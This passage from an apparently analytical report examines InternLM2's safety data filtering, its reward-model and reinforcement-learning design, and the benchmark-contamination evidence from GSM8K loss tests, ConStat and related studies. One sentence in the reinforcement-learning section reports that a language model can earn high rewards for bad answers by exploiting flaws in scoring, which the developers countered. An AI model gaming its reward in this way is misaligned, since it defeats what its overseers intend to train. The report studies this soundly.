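| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering of the model's activations | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Untreated, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but with any of the four treatments it was less toxic. Li and colleagues argue that after seeing enough toxic text, a model represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to everything else. To check this, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers detected toxicity more accurately in a model that had seen 4chan text. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10 per cent 4chan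 text and shrank with more.

These were small models with little training, and 4chan is an extreme source, so 10 per cent isn't a general recommendation. The row on preferences is the most relevant to InternLM2, because its developers also used preference data after pretraining.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar effect with harmful requests. They rated web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave every model the same safety training and fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The model trained on all the raw text complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 per cent for the model trained only on text rated 0.

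Maini and colleagues think the second model had never learned what harmful material looks like, so it couldn't respond to it properly. They then restored some of the missing subjects in a safer form by rewriting mildly harmful pages as educational text, which lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 per cent, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 per cent. Keeping only text rated 0 is probably much stricter than WanJuan-CC's filtering, so the five-point increase may not apply to WanJuan-CC.

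O'Brien and colleagues suggest a speculative way to reconcile these findings. Specific knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves a gap. Toxicity and willingness to help with harm are general tendencies that require no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up almost anywhere. This explanation fits the experiments so far. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered ones didn't consistently resist better than the unfiltered ones.

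The filters for WanJuan-CC and InternLM2 target pornography and toxic text, the kinds of content whose removal seems to help least. They probably made the base models less likely to produce such text unprompted, but they may have had little effect on the finished chat models, or even made them slightly worse.

More recent work also suggests that filtering is only a first step. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image models trained only on pictures that had passed a filter still produced some unsafe images. Later fine-tuning, even on entirely safe data, made this worse.

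### Later corpora and China's standards

The team continued to filter for safety in WanJuanSiLu, a 2025 web corpus in languages such as Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese. Extending filters to more languages is difficult, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the internet's many languages, cultural bias in moderation and the importance of context among the main obstacles.

The laboratory's newer models, Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro, build on Qwen, whose original data did not go through these filters. The laboratory then added a great deal of scientific text. The filters that the Intern-S1 Team describes test this text for quality and subject matter, and the caption filter for Intern-S1-Pro tests only for quality. Because the newer models train on so much science, filters for dangerous knowledge matter more than they did for InternLM2. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives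 the example of virology papers, which could make a model more useful for harmful biology.

China also has standards for training data. Under TC260-003, a technical document from early 2024, providers of public AI services should sample each source and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025. The WanJuan 1.0 and WanJuan-CC papers cite neither, which is unsurprising given their dates, and Cai and colleagues don't mention TC260-003 when they describe InternLM2's filters.

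### InternLM2's alignment data

After pretraining, Cai and colleagues trained InternLM2 on 10 million instructions with answers, covering conversation, mathematics, code and other tasks. They say they screened these for helpfulness and harmlessness, but don't explain who or what did the screening, by what standard, or how many examples failed. They credit neither OpenDataLab nor WanJuan in their account of the alignment data.

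Cai and colleagues disclose more about their preference data. They trained a reward model on up to 2.4 million pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. The pairs cover dialogue, writing, summaries, code and mathematics. The most helpful answer to a question can also be the most harmful, and Meta's Llama 2 team had used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Cai and colleagues used a single model and changed its system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to select which kind of preference it applied.

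They also adjusted the training so that difficult pairs counted for more. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of r₁ and the other r₂, it assigns the human choice a probability P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss for the pair is:

L = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − ½))² × log P

When the model ranks the wrong answer higher, P is below ½, so the bracket equals 1 and the loss is the usual −log P. When the model ranks the pair correctly, the bracket shrinks the loss, multiplying it by 0.64 at P = 0.6 and by 0.04 at P = 0.9, so easy pairs have almost no influence. A second term keeps the scores between −5 and 5.

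To test the system prompts, Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model with and without them and measured how often it chose the answer that people had preferred:

| Test | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 72.48% | 73.19% |
| Helpfulness, first set | 73.26% | 75.10% |
| Helpfulness, second set | 64.45% | 66.98% |
| Summaries | 68.25% | 75.37% |
| Reddit replies | 69.24% | 75.76% |
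| Mathematics | 72.11% | 77.18% |

Harmlessness improved by only 0.7 points, the smallest gain of the six, even though the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was a main reason for the design. The prompts seem to help most in distinguishing quite different tasks. The harmlessness score of 73 per cent is still far above the 37 per cent that UltraRM, another group's reward model, got on the same test. Guessing would get about 50 per cent, so UltraRM presumably tends to rate the more helpful answer higher even when it is harmful.

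The team then used the reward model in three rounds of reinforcement learning. A language model can earn high rewards for bad answers by exploiting flaws in the scoring. When the researchers spotted such a pattern, they added 20 to 100 pairs that trained the reward model to reject it. Professional annotators also compared answers from successive versions of InternLM2, which gave the reward model a slower but broader update.

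Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model's answers better match people's preferences. It raised the 20-billion-parameter model's win rate from 15.2 to 31.4 per cent on CompassArena, a set of Chinese questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But CompassArena and the report's four other alignment benchmarks mainly measure answer quality and instruction following. Cai and colleagues report no test of how often the finished model refuses harmful requests.

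## Checking whether benchmark questions leaked into training

A benchmark score is a poor measure of a model's ability if the model has already seen the questions. Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in the training data, is hard to avoid in a corpus of trillions of tokens because people copy popular tests across the web. Deduplication doesn't prevent it, because although it can reduce a hundred copies of a question to one, the model still trains on the remaining copy.

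### InternLM2's last training phase

Cai and colleagues pretrained InternLM2 in three phases. The first two used ordinary text and then longer documents, and took up about 99 per cent of the training steps. For the last phase, the team collected 24.4 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the pretraining total, to strengthen abilities such as reasoning and mathematics. About 16 billion were science and technology text, and 2.2 billion covered other special domains. The team describes the remaining 6.3 billion only as "selected high quality data". Some of the data for this phase came from open datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

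The laboratory released the model from before this phase as InternLM2-7B-Base and the one from after it as InternLM2-7B. Their scores differ widely on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.0 | 70.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.1 | 56.1 |
| GAOKAO (Chinese college entrance exam) | 40.7 | 58.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.9 | 20.2 |
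| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 54.1 | 51.8 |

The GAOKAO gain is uncertain because the report's table of exam results gives the 7-billion and 20-billion Base models identical scores on all five exams. One row is probably a copying error, and the score of 40.7 may belong to the larger model. The programming results are also odd. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python programs, yet the model gained 25 points on one and lost 2 on the other.

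Large gains from so little data are a reason to check for leaked questions, but they can have other causes. Cai and colleagues built the chat models in most of their tables from the Base version, which had not been through the last phase. After instruction training alone, the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 68.8 on GSM8K and 61.6 on HumanEval. Ordinary instructions raised the scores about as much as the special data did, and perhaps both mainly trained the model to apply what it had already learned. This isn't conclusive, because Cai and colleagues don't report whether the instructions included benchmark questions.

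Cai and colleagues write that they filtered out data related to test sets. They don't explain how they did so, how much they removed, or whether they looked for reworded questions as well as exact copies. They did publish one contamination test, on GSM8K.

### The GSM8K loss test

GSM8K contains about 8,500 word problems written by people, each requiring two to eight steps of arithmetic. About 1,300 form the test split, and developers may train on the rest, the training split. For comparison, Cai and colleagues used a reference set of similar problems written by GPT-4. They measured the model's language-modelling loss on the questions and answers in each set, and calculated two differences:

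Δ₁ = L(test) − L(reference)

Δ₂ = L(test) − L(training)

A model trained on none of the three sets should have about the same loss on each, so both differences should be near zero. Training on the test questions would lower the test loss and make Δ₁ negative. Training on the training split would lower the loss on that split and make Δ₂ positive.

The method probably comes from *Skywork* (2023), a technical report on a Chinese and English language model. The report appeared five months earlier and defines the two differences in almost the same words. Cai and colleagues don't credit it for the test, although they use a dataset from the Skywork developers elsewhere in their own report.

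| Model | Reference loss | Test loss | Training loss | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Base | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.46 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| InternLM2-20B-Base | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.17 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-7B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

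For InternLM2-7B, Δ₂ is 1.48 − 1.14 = 0.34. The model's perplexity is therefore about 1.4 times (e^0.34) as high on test problems as on training problems. Before the last phase, the two were practically equal. The 20-billion-parameter model shows the same change.

The last phase therefore very likely included the GSM8K training split or something close to it. *Skywork* interprets a high Δ₂ as a sign of training on that split "or similar data", which could include reworded versions. Meta's Llama2-7B shows no such sign, while Alibaba's Qwen-7B shows a stronger one. The first InternLM models fall in between, with a Δ₂ of 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.11 for the 20-billion-parameter one in *Skywork*'s measurements. Cai and colleagues report the results for InternLM2 but don't discuss them.

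Δ₁ is 0.02, which gives no sign that the test questions leaked. But it fell during the last phase, because the loss dropped by 0.25 on the test split and by only 0.18 on the reference set. Training on the other GSM8K problems could explain this, since they probably resemble the test problems more closely than GPT-4's imitations do. A small leak of test questions could also explain it, and average losses can't distinguish between the two explanations.

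### Why the training split matters

Developers are free to train on a benchmark's training split, as OpenAI did with GSM8K for GPT-4, but doing so can make a score misleading. The Skywork developers further trained an early version of their model on 1 billion tokens of science and mathematics data similar to the benchmarks. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7, but it became worse at predicting ordinary English web text, with its loss rising from 1.86 to 2.09.

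InternLM2-7B's gain on GSM8K was almost the same size, about 35 points. Its score of 70.8 is far above Llama2-7B's 16.2, but part of that gap may reflect training on GSM8K problems. Readers can't tell how much, because Cai and colleagues didn't train a version without those problems.

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by another method. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the GSM8K problems, then compared how well 31 models predicted the original and reworded versions. A model that has memorised a problem should do noticeably better on the original wording. InternLM2, though not its Base version, was among the models with the strongest signs of having trained on the training split, along with Qwen and another Chinese series, Aquila2. Xu and colleagues consider training on that split acceptable but want developers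 to disclose it, and they propose a standard form for this. Their audit isn't wholly independent, since one of the four authors was also affiliated with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect. They count a model as contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its performance on comparable questions would predict, however that came about. They use three kinds of comparison:

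- **Syntax-specific:** the same questions in different words. A model that does much worse on these has memorised the wording.
- **Sample-specific:** new questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the style of the benchmark. A model that does much worse on these has learned the particular questions.
- **Benchmark-specific:** a different benchmark for the same skill. A gap here is the mildest kind, and harder to interpret.

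The comparison questions may be harder or easier than the originals, so the researchers first ran about 20 well-known models on both sets. They matched the scores by rank and fitted a smooth curve H, which converts a score on the comparison set into an expected score on the original. The estimated inflation is:

δ = score on the original − H(score on the comparison set)

In the paper's example, a model scores 60 per cent on the comparison set, so its expected score on the original is 37 per cent. It actually scores 72 per cent, so the gap, δ, is 35 points. Dekoninck and colleagues repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to estimate how likely a gap that large would be by chance. To validate the method, they deliberately contaminated dozens of models, and the sample-specific test detected 98 per cent of them.

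They tested four InternLM2 models: the 1.8-billion and 7-billion general models and two 7-billion models for mathematics. None showed significant sample-specific contamination on any of the four benchmarks tested, which were GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and the science test ARC. There were significant benchmark-specific effects on two of them:

| Model | Benchmark | Score (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | 95% lower bound |
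|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | GSM8K | 62.09 | 19.27 | 7.98 |
| InternLM2-Math-7B | GSM8K | 72.93 | 39.40 | 27.15 |
| InternLM2-7B | HellaSwag | 80.10 | 6.58 | 3.19 |
| InternLM2-Math-7B | HellaSwag | 77.65 | 8.55 | 3.11 |
| InternLM2-Math-Base-7B | HellaSwag | 79.65 | 11.41 | 5.51 |

Dekoninck and colleagues see "very little evidence of contamination" in these models overall. They compared GSM8K, which lets a model write out its working, with MathQA, a multiple-choice test that requires an immediate answer. A small model trained to reason step by step will do better on GSM8K than on MathQA even if it has never seen a GSM8K problem. They explain the 36-point effect for Microsoft's Phi-2 in the same way.

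They offer no specific explanation for the smaller effects on HellaSwag. It was compared with LAMBADA, the last-word test, which is quite a different task. In the WanJuan-CC experiment, changing the web corpus raised scores on LAMBADA and lowered them on HellaSwag, so a gap between the two doesn't have to come from leaked questions.

Neither the loss test nor ConStat shows a clear sign that GSM8K test questions leaked. Their results are also compatible on the training split. Training on GSM8K problems should help a model with new problems in the same style, which would leave the sample-specific result clean, and help it less with MathQA. The 19-point effect fits this explanation, but the difference in answer format could also produce it. Running ConStat on InternLM2-7B-Base would help separate the two explanations, because that model has the same design but shows no sign of exposure to the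 training split. Dekoninck and colleagues don't report a result for it.

### Leaks that the tests can miss

Neither test covers HumanEval or GAOKAO, where InternLM2 also made large gains. GAOKAO is an obvious candidate for a check because it consists of real exam questions from 2010 to 2022, and He's team had already collected 4 million documents of Chinese exam material for WanJuan 1.0. It is unknown whether the two overlap or whether InternLM2 trained on that part of WanJuan.

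The loss test also depends heavily on its set-up. For Qwen-7B, *Skywork* reports a Δ₁ of −0.03, while Cai and colleagues report 0.13. This 0.16 difference is much larger than the 0.02 reported for InternLM2-7B, so a value near zero can't rule out a small leak. ConStat's curve corrects for the difficulty of the comparison questions, but it will underestimate contamination if the models used to fit it are contaminated themselves.

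Changes in wording or format can also hide a leak. Aquila2's developers accidentally trained it on the whole GSM8K test split. When Xu and colleagues examined the 34-billion-parameter version, it kept predicting "The answer is" where the original has a row of hash signs, so a search for exact matches would have missed much of the evidence.

Translated test questions are a particular concern for a model trained in both Chinese and English. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English. All four improved, with Mistral-7B rising from 57.7 to 69.0 per cent. A detection method based on the probabilities the models gave to the English text did no better than chance. The GSM8K loss test also relies on the original wording, so it could probably miss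 a translated leak. ConStat's sample-specific test should be more likely to detect one, because it measures whether the higher score carries over to new questions. It detected contamination in models that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained on reworded GSM8K problems, though they didn't try translations.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) points out that low loss on a test doesn't prove memorisation, and looks for more direct evidence. The researchers give a base model a few solved examples and a test question, let it continue past its answer, and check whether it writes out other questions from the same test with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1 per cent of the GSM8K test this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8 per cent. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2. They didn't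 test any InternLM model, but InternLM2's weights are public, so anyone could run the same check on it.

### Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro

The laboratory has published less about contamination in its newer models. The sections of *Intern-S1* on pretraining and instruction data don't mention removing benchmark questions or testing for leakage. This matters because the training data included exam-style problems in six sciences. The team checked that each problem had a question, an answer and an explanation, but doesn't mention comparing the problems with the benchmarks it later used. Intern-S1 could also have inherited leaks from Qwen3, the model it was built on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that developers can't assume a public base model is uncontaminated.

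*Intern-S1-Pro* describes no contamination check in its account of the data, the training or the main results. It calls one of its benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, "contamination-free" because the organisers keep adding new programming problems, but that feature of LiveCodeBench doesn't show whether questions from the other benchmarks leaked into training.

Intern-S1-Pro's result on Biology-Instruction, a benchmark of tasks with DNA, RNA and protein sequences, raises the training-split problem again. The model scored 52.5, compared with 12.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Intern-S1-Pro Team discloses that it trained the model on the same underlying dataset as a specialised biology model released with the benchmark. That model, which scored 39.2, is therefore a fairer comparison than general models that may never have been trained on these tasks.
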